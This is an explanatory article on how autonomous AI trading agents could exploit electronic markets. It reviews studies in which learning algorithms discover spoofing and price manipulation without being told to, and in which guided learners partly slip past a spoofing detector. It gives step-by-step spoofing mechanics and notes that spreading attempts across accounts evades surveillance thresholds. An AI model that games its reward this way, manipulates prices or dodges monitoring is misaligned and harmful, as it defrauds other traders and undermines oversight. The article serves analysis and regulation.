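# How electronic financial markets are vulnerable to exploitation by autonomous AI

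## How electronic markets work and who trades in them

Electronic financial markets are venues where software matches buyers and sellers of shares, bonds, currencies, futures and crypto tokens. Most trading now takes place on them, and programs send, change and cancel orders faster than a person can follow. Some of these programs are autonomous trading agents, which are AI systems that choose and place trades without a person approving each one. Such an agent exploits a market when it profits from a weakness in the venue's rules, or in how other traders behave, at those traders' expense. For example, it might drive a price up to attract other buyers and then sell to them. Ordinary arbitrage is not exploitation in this sense. If a share is offered at $100.00 on one exchange and someone on another bids $100.05, a program can buy on the first and sell on the second. Both counterparties get a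 price they asked for, and the two prices move closer together. Profiting from better forecasts is not exploitation either, even though the worse forecaster loses money. The distinction matters even to people who never trade, because these prices determine what a pension is worth and what a company pays to raise money. It also matters because market abuse law developed around human traders, whose motives a court could ask about.

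### The order book

Most share and futures venues use a limit order book, a live list of offers to buy and sell, ranked by price and then by time of arrival. (Much bond and currency trading instead uses quotes that dealers give on request, but most of what follows applies there too.) A limit order specifies a quantity and the worst acceptable price. For example, a buyer might order 200 shares at no more than $99.99 each. If no seller accepts that price, the order stays in the book until someone trades against it or the buyer cancels it. A market order specifies only a quantity and trades immediately at the best prices available.

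The best bid is the highest price any resting buyer will pay, the best offer is the lowest price any resting seller will accept, and the spread is the gap between them. Depth is the number of shares waiting at each price. A market is liquid when traders can buy or sell a lot quickly without moving the price far, which in practice means a narrow spread and plenty of depth.

Suppose the best bid is $99.99 and three groups of sellers are waiting at different prices above it. A market order to buy 600 shares arrives and trades with the lowest-priced sellers first, then with those asking more.

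| Offer price | Shares on offer | Shares the order takes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100.01 | 200 | 200 | $20,002 |
| $100.02 | 300 | 300 | $30,006 |
| $100.04 | 500 | 100 | $10,004 |

The buyer pays $60,012, or $100.02 a share on average, a cent more than the best offer before the trade. The best offer is now $100.04, with 400 shares left. The spread has widened from two cents to five, and the midpoint between bid and offer has risen from $100.00 to $100.015, although nobody has learned anything new about the company. This is price impact, the change in price that a trade itself causes. Some of it usually fades as new sellers offer shares at $100.01. Some of it may stay if other traders conclude that the buyer had a reason to want 600 shares quickly.

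An order's impact depends on depth as much as on the order's size, and depth can disappear. The sellers at $100.02 can cancel at any time before they trade. If they cancel a millisecond before the order arrives, the buyer takes 200 shares at $100.01 and the other 400 at $100.04, and pays $100.03 on average. Traders have good reasons to cancel, because a quote that was sensible a second ago may now let someone else profit at their expense. But the freedom to cancel also makes spoofing possible, which is placing orders one intends to cancel in order to mislead others about supply or demand.

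Many of the resting orders belong to market makers, traders who continuously offer both to buy and to sell and who earn the gap between the two prices. A market maker who buys 200 shares at $99.99 and sells them at $100.01 makes $4. Market makers risk losing money to customers who know more than they do. If the buyer of the 600 shares had early word of good results, and the price is $100.10 an hour later, the market maker who sold the first 200 at $100.01 has given up $18, as much as it would earn by buying and selling 900 shares at the usual two-cent gap.

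Market makers usually cannot see who is behind an order, so they treat the orders themselves as evidence and raise their quotes when buying is heavy. When they cannot tell what is happening, they widen the spread, or cancel all their quotes and wait. Many have no duty to keep quoting, and if enough of them leave at once, ordinary selling can make a price fall very far, as happened in the US Flash Crash of 2010.

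Other traders read the order book in much the same way, so anyone who can place orders can influence what others in the market believe. This was already true when all traders were people, but now software also places orders and reads the book.

### Fixed rules, learned rules and language models

The oldest trading software follows fixed rules that a programmer has written for each circumstance. *AI in Trading* (2026), a practitioners' review from the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), an industry-led body for wholesale markets, gives the example of an algorithm that splits up a large order and schedules the pieces to trade near the day's volume-weighted average price. Splitting an order can save money. In the order book example, a buyer who takes 200 shares at $100.01 three times, waiting in between for sellers to refill that price, pays $6 less for 600 shares than the buyer who took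 all 600 at once, provided the sellers do come back. Most high-frequency trading also follows simple rules, for quoting, cancelling and arbitrage, run on very fast machines. Fixed rules can go badly wrong because of a bug or the reactions of other programs, but an investigator can afterwards read the code and find the instruction responsible.

Reinforcement learning removes that instruction. It is training by trial and error, in which software learns the actions that bring the most reward. Goldstein, in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, draws the line at this point: such algorithms find their own strategies, including ones that the people who deployed them would not have envisioned. Goldstein, an economist at the Wharton School who runs simulated markets full of these learners, works mainly with a form called Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth in each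 situation. One can picture a table with a row for every situation and a column for every action. After each step the software revises a single cell:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

The state s is the situation the software was in (say, "the price has just risen and I hold no shares"), and a is the action it took, such as buying 100 shares. Q(s, a) is the current estimate of what that action is worth in that state, counting later profits as well as immediate ones. The arrow means "replace the old estimate with". The reward r is the profit or loss that followed immediately, s′ is the new state, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest estimate in the new state's row, across every available action a′. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the new experience gets relative to everything learned before. The discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, sets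 how much a dollar in the next step counts relative to a dollar now.

Suppose the software's estimate for buying after a rise is $2.00, with α at 0.1 and γ at 0.95. It buys, makes $1.00, and arrives in a state whose best action has an estimate of $4.00. The bracketed term is 1.00 + 0.95 × 4.00, or $4.80, so the new estimate is 0.9 × 2.00 + 0.1 × 4.80, or $2.28. If γ were zero, only immediate profit would count. The bracketed term would be $1.00, and the same experience would lower the estimate to $1.90. A learner with a high γ can therefore learn to choose actions that earn little or even lose money at first, because of where they lead. Examples include buying at a loss to push a price up and holding back today so that a rival will hold back tomorrow.

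The table is useful only once the software has tried different actions. The software must therefore balance exploration, which means trying an action whose worth is uncertain, against exploitation, which in machine learning means choosing the action with the highest current estimate, not taking advantage of other traders. A common method is to pick an action at random with probability ε and the action with the highest estimate otherwise. Goldstein notes that designers generally reduce the rate of exploration as the estimates become more reliable. On one standard schedule, ε equals e^(−βt), where t is the number of rounds played and β is a small constant. With β at 0.00001, the software still acts at random 37 per cent of the time after 100,000 rounds, and less than 1 per cent of the time after 500,000. If a good action does badly in its first few trials and exploration then all but stops,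 the software may not try it again, and its estimate can stay low permanently.

A person chooses the reward, the available actions and a few settings, but nobody writes the strategy. The table is also too small for a real market. Ten price levels with ten possible depths at each make ten billion states, so practical systems replace the table with a neural network that estimates Q even for states it has not encountered before. An investigator who inspects such a system finds millions of numerical weights rather than a written trading rule.

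A language-model trading agent is a large language model given tools, data and permission to trade. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, distinguish these agents from conventional algorithmic trading by their adaptability and their grasp of context in ordinary language. In the designs they review, several copies of a model act as analysts, researchers, managers and traders. The analysts read prices and news, the researchers and managers weigh what the analysts produce, and the trader decides whether to buy, hold or sell. This requires very little training in a market. The model has learned from a vast body of general text, and its user states the trading goal in a sentence.

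A language model that must read and write text before acting is too slow to compete with a high-frequency program for a stale quote. In one of its illustrative cases, FMSB gives latency, the delay before a system responds, as the reason for keeping language-model output several steps away from the market. But a language model can act on the meaning of a headline, a filing or a rumour, which means a false headline can also influence its trades.

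In practice, firms mix the three. FMSB gives the example of a currency dealer that uses a language model to distil news and central-bank material into a signal, statistical models to turn that signal and others into price forecasts, and a reinforcement learner to adjust client prices and the timing of trades. The dealer checks every order against fixed limits on position, size and price before sending it. There may be no clear answer to whether "an AI" made a given trade at such a firm.

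### How much autonomous trading exists in late 2026

According to Goldstein, no available data show which market participants rely on which algorithms, and this is a reason to study simulated markets instead. Goldstein also argues that the results should carry over to real markets because algorithms, unlike laboratory volunteers, are not aware of being in an experiment. This addresses one common worry about experiments but not another, which is that the simulated market may differ from the real one in ways that change what an algorithm learns.

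The best account of AI use in professional markets is FMSB's, from February 2026. Practitioners most often mention using AI models to forecast prices or volumes, or to estimate liquidity, as inputs to conventional software that does the trading. AI also helps decide which venue should receive an order, or turns a client's chat message into a trade ticket. FMSB found no market-facing system operating with full autonomy, understood that generative AI was not being used to trade directly, and did not expect firms to hand the supervision of trading to AI in the near term.

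FMSB's account calls for some caution because it draws on discussions with FMSB's own members, who have an interest in showing that existing controls are adequate, and it gives no figures. FMSB also defines "full autonomy" narrowly, as operation without human supervision or intervention. A trader who watches many algorithms and can stop any of them is supervising, but does not and could not approve each order. FMSB itself notes that many firms already leave most of their trading decisions to automated processes. If a learned model makes the choices in such a process, the result may be an autonomous trading agent in the sense that matters for exploitation, even when a person is supervising it.

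St. Clair (2026) reported on 26 November, in *Agentic traders 'a long way off,' say their human counterparts*, that professional traders still expected to stay in work for a while because of the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships.

Retail brokerages, by contrast, moved quickly to offer trading agents. According to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026), the brokerage Public began rolling them out on 31 March, followed by Robinhood on 27 May, the crypto exchange Coinbase on 11 June and SoFi late that month. Kraken, another crypto exchange, has said that agents will be central to its next app redesign.

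Robinhood's version is the best documented. Customers open and fund a separate account, then connect an outside AI agent to it through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that lets agents use other companies' data and services. The agent can analyse the customer's holdings and trade with the money in the separate account. Robinhood (2026) told customers in its launch statement that the agent may place orders without their direct input on each one, and that the company does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the agents. Customers get a notification after each trade and can disconnect the agent with a tap.

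Customers had opened more than 70,000 of these accounts by early July, according to The Information, when Robinhood had 27.7 million customers. On 29 September, Robinhood (2026) reported that over 150,000 customers had such accounts and announced agents built into its own app, for people who would not know how to connect one. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, described a demonstration in which the user named an agent, picked one of three models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and typed plain instructions such as "Buy $200 of Ford stock". Roberts reported that all of Robinhood's roughly 29 million customers would have access that week, but Robinhood said only that eligible customers in the United States would get the agents "soon". The in-app version was running by the company's earnings call in late October.

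Robinhood claimed that agents use its tools almost 30 million times a day. Roberts wrote that agents were "transacting" on the platform that often, but the tools include market data and portfolio information as well as orders, so not every use is a trade. The figure works out to about 200 uses per day for each of the 150,000 accounts, which is plausible for software that keeps checking prices but would be an extraordinary number of trades for a small investor.

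The accounts are small. Chief executive Vlad Tenev said on the October call that customers held more than $250 million in them, according to 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese translation of the call. The translation garbles some other figures, but if this one is right, the average account held around $1,700, or less if customers had opened more accounts since September. Agents managed about 0.06% of the nearly $400 billion that the same translation gives for the whole platform.

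An agentic account does not necessarily trade autonomously, either. In the in-app version, Robinhood requires customers to approve each trade by default, but they can turn this requirement off. The company has not published how many do. The agent is effectively a research assistant as long as the customer reads each order before approving it.

Many people also experiment with AI traders outside the brokerages, and this activity is even harder to measure. Wang and Saxena report that the most widely used academic design for a language-model trader has more than 100,000 stars on GitHub, the code-sharing site, where a star is roughly a bookmark. But none of the seven academic designs with published code that they examined included code for sending orders to a market. A user who wants to trade with one has to build that part and any safeguards around it.

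On this evidence, professional trading systems use reinforcement learning and other AI methods, though outsiders cannot measure how much, and the people supervising them do not approve each order. Language-model agents that can run an account alone are spreading quickly among retail customers but control very little money. How far a small sum moves a price depends on the other orders in the book. The 600-share order in the example above cost about $60,000. If one in a thousand of Robinhood's agentic accounts bought four shares each at the same moment, they would buy 600 shares in total and move the price just as far.

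## Why fast markets attract autonomous traders and reward exploitation

Software that learns by trial and error needs data it can read, a score to improve and many low-stakes attempts. Few parts of the economy supply these as readily as an electronic market. Several features that make these markets easy to learn from also make it easier to profit at other traders' expense.

### What a learner gains from an electronic market

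An order book is already a table of numbers, so software can use it with little preparation. *Tracking High-Frequency Trading Activity in China and Its Effects on Market Quality* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that the best quotes for shares on the Shenzhen exchange changed between 1.3 and 7 times a second on average in the first hour of trading, depending on the size of the company. Fast firms receive every order and can rebuild the book as it stood at each millisecond, while small investors typically see a snapshot every three to six seconds. In one example, the book for the battery maker CATL changed 22 times in 50 milliseconds. A small investor would have seen at most one of those 22 versions, and so risks trading at a price that others know is out of date. However, a program that learns from fast data can also learn from orders that someone placed to mislead it.

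Fast markets give a trading program quick feedback on its profit. After buying a share, it can check within seconds whether the price has risen. If it tries something every ten seconds, it gets 2,340 results in a trading day of six and a half hours, or 234,000 if it trades 100 shares. At the higher rate, it needs just over two days to complete 500,000 rounds, the point at which the learner described earlier had almost stopped exploring. But the program can make $10 by forecasting well or by misleading a counterparty, and if it learns only from profit, it is rewarded equally for both. *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), a study by the Dutch markets regulator AFM, warns of "specification gaming", in which software meets its stated target in a way its designers did not want.

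Programs place orders through a programming interface, a set of commands that a broker or exchange accepts from other software. Koltsova (2026) reports in *Your Next Toxic Flow Might Be Artificial* that the trading platforms TraderEvolution and cTrader opened their interfaces to AI agents in January and May 2026, and that two engineers at Revolut used AI tools to build a working market-making system in about half an hour. Brokers can still check these orders automatically for size and available money. But a dealer who took orders by telephone might have asked why a customer kept cancelling them, and an interface doesn't include a check for that unless someone builds one.

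Cancelling an order costs almost nothing. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) reports that the London Stock Exchange had no order-management charge for ordinary limit orders, and that its surcharge of five pence a message applied only to traders who sent at least 500 orders for every trade. A learning algorithm can therefore place an order, observe how other traders react and withdraw it, paying nothing unless someone trades with the order first. Spoofing is just as cheap. Guo and colleagues note that exploratory orders are more costly on Chinese exchanges because the exchanges watch closely for high cancellation rates and bursts of orders.

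On most exchanges, traders see orders but not names, so someone who misleads the market can trade with the same people minutes later without harming their reputation. Anonymity also protects honest investors, since a pension fund would pay more if everyone knew it had a million shares to buy. This protection is incomplete, though. AFM points out that when a few firms dominate trading, they can more easily signal who they are through their orders and adapt to particular rivals.

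Aquilina and colleagues count 16 exchanges and more than 50 other venues that trade US shares, whose prices move with those of related futures, options and funds. A program can use activity in one market to predict another, or push a price in one to profit from a position in another. Each exchange sees only its own part of this activity. Prices also reach traders at different speeds. *Engineered Simultaneity* (2026) notes that in 2015 and 2016, US quotes took about 1,128 microseconds (millionths of a second) to arrive through the consolidated public feed, compared with tens of microseconds through the exchanges' direct feeds. The public feed has since become faster. The gap matters most in dark pools, venues that hide orders until they trade and often copy their prices from an exchange. *Sharks in the dark* (2023), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, estimated that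 at least 4% of trading in such pools took place at out-of-date prices. High-frequency firms were on the profitable side of 96 to 99% of those trades.

Finally, many counterparties follow predictable rules. Suppose a fund's software wants 600 shares and buys them 200 at a time, waiting for sellers to refill the offer at $100.01. After the first purchase, a program that recognises the pattern buys the next 500 shares on offer, 200 at $100.01 and 300 at $100.02, and offers them at $100.03. If the fund keeps to its schedule, it pays $8 more for its last 400 shares than it would have paid at $100.01. The program makes $3 even if it sells its leftover 100 shares at the best bid of $99.99. AFM distinguishes this strategy from traditional front-running because it relies on repeated observation rather than inside information. A learning program can do this more consistently than a person.

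### Latency races

Speed can be worth money even when every trader has the same information. Take the market maker who offers 200 shares at $100.01, and suppose that share-index futures jump in Chicago, so that the share is now worth about $100.05. A latency race follows:

1. The news reaches the market maker and three other fast firms at practically the same moment.
2. The offer at $100.01 is now stale, meaning that it reflects old information. The market maker sends a message to cancel it, and the other three firms each send an order to buy at that price.
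3. The exchange processes messages for each share one at a time, in order of arrival.
4. If a buy order arrives first, that firm gets 200 shares at four cents less than they are worth and makes $8. The other two buyers get nothing, and the market maker receives a notice that its cancellation came too late.
5. Traders post new quotes around $100.05.

If all four firms are equally fast, the market maker loses three races out of four. Each loss costs it $8, twice the $4 it earns by buying and selling 200 shares at the usual two-cent gap. To recover these losses, it widens the gap for everybody.

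This is close to ordinary arbitrage and is generally legal. Unlike in ordinary arbitrage, the market maker would have withdrawn the offer given a few more microseconds, and the winner's profit depends on the exchange's rule of handling messages one at a time. Aquilina and colleagues regard it as a flaw in market design.

Races are hard to measure because a failed order or a late cancellation leaves no trace in the order book. Aquilina and colleagues, two of whom worked at the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), obtained all messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange for 350 large companies over 43 trading days in 2015, including the failure notices. They counted a race when at least two traders tried to trade against or cancel the same quote, at least one succeeded and one failed, and the messages arrived too close together for the second to be a response to the first.

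| What they measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Races per day in an average FTSE 100 share | 537, or about one a minute |
| Winner's lead over the first loser | Most often 5–10 microseconds; median 46, mean 79 |
| Share of FTSE 100 trading volume in races | About 22% |
| Average profit per race | About £2 |
| Yearly profit, UK shares | About £60 million |
| Yearly profit, shares worldwide | About $5 billion (range $2.3–8.4 billion) |

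Six firms won 82% of the races. They did about 80% of the taking but had posted only 42% of the quotes taken, so on balance money went from slower firms to faster ones. Aquilina and colleagues estimated that eliminating races would lower investors' cost of trading by 17%, though estimates ranged from 7% to 42% depending on how they defined a race. The worldwide total is much less certain than the London one. They calculated it by applying the London rate, 0.0042% of trading volume, to other countries' share markets, and it excludes futures, bonds and currencies.

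The same method gave about $7 billion for 2020, when the pandemic made trading unusually heavy. *The World's Fastest Matching Engine Algorithm* (2026) still cites the $5 billion estimate, which relies on the 2015 data. It puts US share trading in 2025 at about $1.1 trillion a day, roughly half of it on exchanges. At the London rate, that half alone would produce about $5.8 billion a year in race profits. But some of it trades in opening and closing auctions, which have no such races, and the 2015 London rate may not hold in New York ten years later. Orders for Chicago futures also reach the exchange within microseconds of each other. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) treats races as the leading explanation, but the exchange's public data omit the failed attempts that would confirm it.

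A simple rule is enough to react to a jump in futures prices, but learning may help a fast firm decide which races to enter, since the winner lost money in about 20% of the London races. AFM reports that competitive advantage is moving from speed alone towards model quality. A weakness that yields £2 each time can support a large business if trading software can exploit it tens of thousands of times a day.

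### When manipulation pays

Winning a race is usually lawful, but spoofing is not, so a would-be manipulator also has to consider the chance of punishment. In the simplest model, the expected profit from one attempt is

G − p × F

where G is the average gain from an attempt, p is the probability that someone detects and punishes it, and F is the penalty.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a spoofing attempt makes $50 when it works, which is 60% of the time, and loses $25 when it fails. G is then 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 25, or $20. If p is 1 in 100,000 and F is $1 million, the expected penalty is $10 per attempt, which leaves an expected profit of $10. A person who makes 20 attempts a day can expect to make $200, which is little reason to risk a career. A program that makes 1,000 attempts a day can expect to make $10,000. On average it gets caught after 100 trading days, by which time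 it has gained $2 million, twice the penalty. To deter it, a regulator would have to raise the penalty above $2 million or more than double the chance of detection.

Small gains make detection less likely. A victim who loses $5 probably won't notice or complain, and an investigator will struggle to tell the loss from bad luck. Suppose the program places smaller orders, so that G falls from $20 to $5 and p falls to 1 in a million. The expected penalty is then $1 and the expected profit is $4. Each attempt earns less, but 4,000 attempts a day still earn an expected $16,000.

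Trading programs are easy to copy, so a manipulator can make more attempts and can also hide them by spreading them across accounts. If a broker's surveillance flags any account with more than 500 suspicious cancellations a day, one account with 1,000 will trigger it, but ten accounts with 100 each will not. Koltsova, a marketing specialist writing in the trade press, says that brokers may see such patterns only by comparing accounts. Not all firms are well equipped to do this. Linklaters' *FCA finds shortcomings in algorithmic trading controls* summarises a review by the UK regulator, which found that some firms' surveillance had not kept up with the scale and complexity of their trading. However, copies of a program tend to trade at the same times and in the same sizes, so an investigator who works out what one of them is doing knows what to look for in the rest.

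Delegating trading to a program can make manipulation harder to punish. A human spoofer may face a fine, a ban or prison. When a program learns to spoof by itself, the trader can say that nobody told it to, and the developer can say that somebody else deployed it. The same FCA review found that some firms had not made clear who was responsible for key parts of deploying an algorithm. The AFM insists that firms remain fully accountable for what their models do, but manipulation laws that depend on intent are harder to apply when no person intended to manipulate the market.

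The learning program may not take the penalty into account at all. In Q-learning, a fine matters only if it enters the reward, and a fine that the firm pays two years later normally does not. Even if it did, the discount factor would make it negligible. With γ at 0.95, a dollar lost 1,000 steps from now is multiplied by 0.95^1,000, so a $1 billion fine would weigh less than a billionth of a cent. This leaves only G in the program's calculation, so its designers have to penalise suspect actions as they happen or make them impossible.

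### What competition removes and what it leaves

Investors were not necessarily better off with human dealers. Even Aquilina and colleagues write that electronic trading has on the whole clearly reduced trading costs. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, cites early evidence that algorithms narrowed spreads and made quotes more informative. If the spread on a $100 share falls from ten cents to two, an investor who buys 200 shares saves $8, while the London estimate of race profits comes to about 84 cents on a trade of that size. But most of the fall in costs happened between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before firms were racing over microseconds, so it is much stronger evidence for electronic trading than for further increases in speed.

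How fast traders use their speed seems to matter more than how many of them there are. In *Data-Driven Measures of High-Frequency Trading*, Ibikunle, Moews and colleagues (2026) trained a model on Nasdaq records from 2009 that identify high-frequency firms, then used it to estimate their activity in 8,314 US shares from 2010 to 2023. A sizeable increase (one standard deviation) in quoting by fast firms went with spreads 28% lower, while the same increase in fast firms taking other people's quotes went with spreads 38% higher. The link between fast quoting and low spreads grew stronger during the Covid-19 crisis, which counts against the idea that fast market makers always disappear under stress. Ibikunle and colleagues caution against treating these figures as precise causal effects, since fast firms may also choose to quote where spreads are already low.

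Guo and colleagues come closer to a causal test. Heavy traffic at the Shenzhen market's opening delays order data by different amounts for different groups of shares. When the data became timely for one group first, its prices became more volatile over short periods, wide spreads became more common and traders posting quotes were more exposed to better-informed traders, but pricing errors fell modestly. China generally forbids investors to resell shares on the day they buy them, which makes market making harder and pushes fast firms towards trading against other traders' quotes. The effects of timely data might well be better in a market without that rule.

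Competition removes many exploitable patterns. If a share is too cheap on one exchange, the first programs to detect this buy it until the gap closes. If a market maker quotes too wide a spread, a rival can undercut it. The fund that bought 200 shares at a time would do better if several programs detected its schedule rather than one, because they would compete to sell to it and one might accept $100.02 instead of $100.03. The fund's broker can also vary the size and timing of its orders, although AFM worries that adaptive algorithms will learn to get around such defences.

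Latency races survive competition because every new piece of public information creates another stale quote. Aldridge describes this as a prisoner's dilemma in which a firm that does not pay for speed loses to rivals that do, so all of them pay, and investors cover the cost through the spread. Faster rivals change who wins the race, but removing the profit requires a change in the exchange's rules, such as batch auctions. Competitors also cannot always enter the race. CMS's *FCA: Investigation under the Competition Act 1998* describes a case about connections between trading venues, in which the London Stock Exchange's parent company and a landlord offered to give others equal access to a rooftop.

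Competition is also an unreliable defence against manipulation. A rival that recognises a fake bid can sell to it, leaving the spoofer with shares it did not want, which limits crude spoofing. But the rival might earn more by buying on the false signal and selling a few seconds later, before the price falls back, and it has little to gain from warning the victims. Competition does not help much either if the main rivals have all learned to keep their spreads wide.

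Large investors who keep losing to order-detecting algorithms can protect themselves by leaving public exchanges. AFM expects that they may move to dark pools or private deals, which would reduce depth on the public exchanges. With fewer shares waiting at each price, a manipulator would need a smaller order to move the market.

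## How a learning algorithm discovers price manipulation

A trader can manipulate a price by displaying orders it plans to cancel, or by making real trades that move the price by more than they cost. A program that learns by trial and error can discover either method without anyone describing it, if some sequence of ordinary actions earns more than honest trading. Researchers have tested this in simulated markets. How well their results apply to real markets depends largely on how the other simulated traders behave.

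### How spoofing works

Suppose a program owns 200 shares that it bought at $100.01. The order book shows 200 shares bid for at $99.99 and 200 on offer at $100.01, so selling immediately would lose $4. A spoofer would instead do the following:

1. It adds a bid for 1,800 shares at $99.99. The 200 shares already bid for at that price are ahead in the queue, so a small seller will trade with those first.
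2. Other programs now detect ten times as many shares bid for as on offer. Many treat this as a sign that the price is about to rise, so they buy and raise their own bids.
3. The spoofer moves its large bid up as the others rise, but keeps it behind them.
4. When someone bids $100.03 for 200 shares, the spoofer sells to them and cancels the large bid.

The spoofer makes $4 instead of losing $4. Without the fake demand, the price drifts back to $100.00, and the buyers hold shares worth $6 less than they paid.

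The spoofer risks somebody trading with the fake order. If a fund sells 2,000 shares at $99.99 just after the first step, and the price then falls to $99.89, the spoofer loses $180 on 1,800 shares it did not want to buy. That loss equals the gains from 45 successful attempts, so spoofers need to cancel their fake orders quickly.

Other traders react to large bids because real ones are informative. Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, in *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, measured this on Nasdaq in April 2023. They summarise the state of the book by its volume imbalance:

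ω = (V_b − V_a) / (V_b + V_a)

Here V_b is the number of shares bid for at the best bid, and V_a is the number on offer at the best offer. The fake bid above raises ω from 0 to 0.82. Cartea and colleagues call the book buy-heavy when ω is above 1/3, meaning buyers want more than twice as many shares as sellers are offering. Market orders to buy Apple shares arrived 0.176 times a second when the book was neutral and 0.525 times a second when it was buy-heavy. The orders were smaller in a buy-heavy book, so the number of shares bought rose by about two thirds rather than tripling. A fake bid would probably have a weaker effect, because good news can bring in real bids and real purchases at the same time.

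### Finding spoofing by trial and error

*Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) presents an early model in which a trader moves around a small grid. Each square is a different portfolio, and the trader's goal is to reach the most profitable one while prices are rising. A shortage of sellers blocks one square. Honest orders cannot get through it, but a spoofing order moves the obstacle elsewhere. The trader loses 1 point for every move and gains 1 for reaching the goal.

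Spoofing was among the best actions in most squares. From one of these squares, a spoofer reached the goal in two moves, while an honest trader needed four. When Martínez-Miranda and colleagues raised the penalty for every manipulative action to 4.53 points, only honest actions remained optimal. Making spoofing unreliable was less effective, because spoofing was still optimal in some squares when it moved the obstacle only 10% of the time.

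This model shows when spoofing is profitable, but not that a learner would discover it. The researchers gave the trader actions already labelled as manipulative, chose a grid on which manipulation could be useful, and computed the best plan from the model's complete rules. In their simulations of 92-day periods in rising US markets, average returns were 7.68% for spoofing, 6.85% for honest trading and 5.83% for buying and holding. But the standard deviation of the spoofing and honest returns was about 6 percentage points, so spoofing's lead of 0.83 points over honest trading is weak evidence that it earns more.

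*Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) tested more directly whether a program could discover spoofing, using a Q-learning program that had no spoofing action. The simulated market contained 1,010 other traders. Of these, 500 placed orders at random around a private valuation, 500 traded when the price differed from their own estimate of value, and ten predicted short-term price changes from the order book. The program received only the answers to a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether it held shares, whether selling now would meet its profit target and whether it had orders waiting. It could buy at once, bid slightly below the market, refresh that bid, sell, cancel or do nothing. Its reward was the profit or loss on each completed position, minus a small charge for every message to the exchange.

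A learner like this can find spoofing in stages. At some point it happens to bid for more shares while it already holds some, which earns nothing and costs a one-cent fee. But the ten order-book traders react to the bid and the price rises, which puts the learner in the state where selling meets its target. Suppose it has already learned that selling in that state is worth $50. With the learning rate of 0.1 and discount factor of 0.95 used earlier, its estimate for bidding while holding shares rises from zero to 0.1 × (−0.01 + 0.95 × 50), or about $4.75. Doing nothing leads to the profitable state less often, so its estimate grows more slowly. The learner therefore bids more often, gets the same result and raises the estimate for bidding again. If it leaves the bid in place after selling, it sometimes buys shares just before the price falls, so it also learns to cancel. Eventually it repeats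 the whole sequence of bidding, waiting, selling and cancelling, although each action is normal by itself.

To detect spoofing, Byrd first ran a hand-written spoofer in the simulated market and trained a neural network on the results. The network takes a trader's last 20 order actions and gives a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means almost certain spoofing. On test data from the same simulator, it misclassified 37 of roughly 520,000 sequences. Byrd then trained several versions of the learning algorithm for ten market days and tested them over another ten, repeating each experiment ten times.

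| Version of the learner | Average spoofing score | Learner's daily profit | Average daily result of the nine slower order-book traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could only buy, sell or wait | 0.000 | $405 | −$1,776 |
| All actions, no guidance | 0.755 | $61,764 | −$756,587 |
| Reduced reward for spoofing | 0.072 | $19,987 | −$86,130 |
| Spoofing actions made less likely | 0.043 | $21,871 | −$83,964 |

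The unguided learner in the table placed bids of 2,500 shares. With 1,500-share bids it made even more, $120,997 a day, and outearned the hand-written spoofer. Larger bids drew a stronger reaction but were riskier. Byrd reports that the unguided learner had rare but catastrophic losses, and suggests that they occurred when someone traded with its fake bids.

In the 1,500-share runs, Byrd's averages imply that the ten order-book traders together lost about $5 million a day, but the learner collected only about 2% of that. Almost all the rest went to the thousand traders who ignored the book and happened to sell when prices were too high or buy when they were too low.

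Byrd tried two ways of using the recogniser to steer the learner. One reduced the reward for a profitable trade in proportion to its spoofing score, so a trade with a score of 0.9 counted for a tenth of its profit. The other scored each possible action before the learner chose one, and made it less likely to choose actions that would complete a spoofing pattern. Both methods cut the average spoofing score by about 90% and left the learner with roughly a third of the profit it made in the table's unguided run.

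Byrd concludes that the guided learners made good profits without learning to spoof, but they may have found a milder way to mislead the slower order-book traders. The guided learners earned about 50 times as much as the learner that could not place fake bids, and the slower traders still lost about 47 times as much as they did against that learner. Some of this could come from legitimate uses of waiting orders. But the recogniser was trained on only one hand-written strategy, so it could have missed other ways of misleading traders. Byrd acknowledges that this kind of guidance can only prevent behaviour that the recogniser detects.

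Spoofing can also arise in learners other than Byrd's. Cartea and colleagues calculated the best strategy for a market maker that seeks profit but tries to avoid holding too many or too few shares. Again, no available action was labelled as spoofing. For every Nasdaq share they examined, the best strategy included spoofing over some range of tolerance for holding unwanted shares. A more tolerant market maker spoofed more often, because having its large order filled was less of a problem. Narrower spreads made spoofing less attractive. These results apply to any algorithm that finds the best fixed strategy in their model, so a better learner would be more likely to spoof.

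### Moving the price with real trades

A trader can manipulate a market without fake orders if its own trades move the price in a way it can profit from. Huberman and Stanzl, in *Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage*, define price manipulation as a round trip with a positive expected profit, where a round trip is a series of trades that buys and sells the same number of shares. The trader only needs to know how prices respond to trades, and needs no information about the company.

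Suppose the price starts at $100.00, a trade of q shares permanently moves it by $0.01 × √q, and each trade executes midway between the prices before and after it.

1. The trader buys 100 shares one at a time. Each purchase raises the price by a cent, so the price climbs to $101.00. The average purchase price is $100.50 and the total cost is $10,050.
2. The trader sells all 100 shares in one block. The square root of 100 is 10, so the price falls by only ten cents, to $100.90. The block sells at $100.95 a share and brings in $10,095.

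The trader makes a $45 profit because 100 small trades move the price ten times as far as one large trade of the same total size. If impact were proportional to size, the block sale would push the price back to $100.00, and the shares would sell for $100.50 on average, which is what the trader paid. Huberman and Stanzl prove that when the permanent impact of trades does not change over time, it must be proportional to size to rule out such profits in general. Temporary impact, which affects only a trade's own price, can take more complicated forms.

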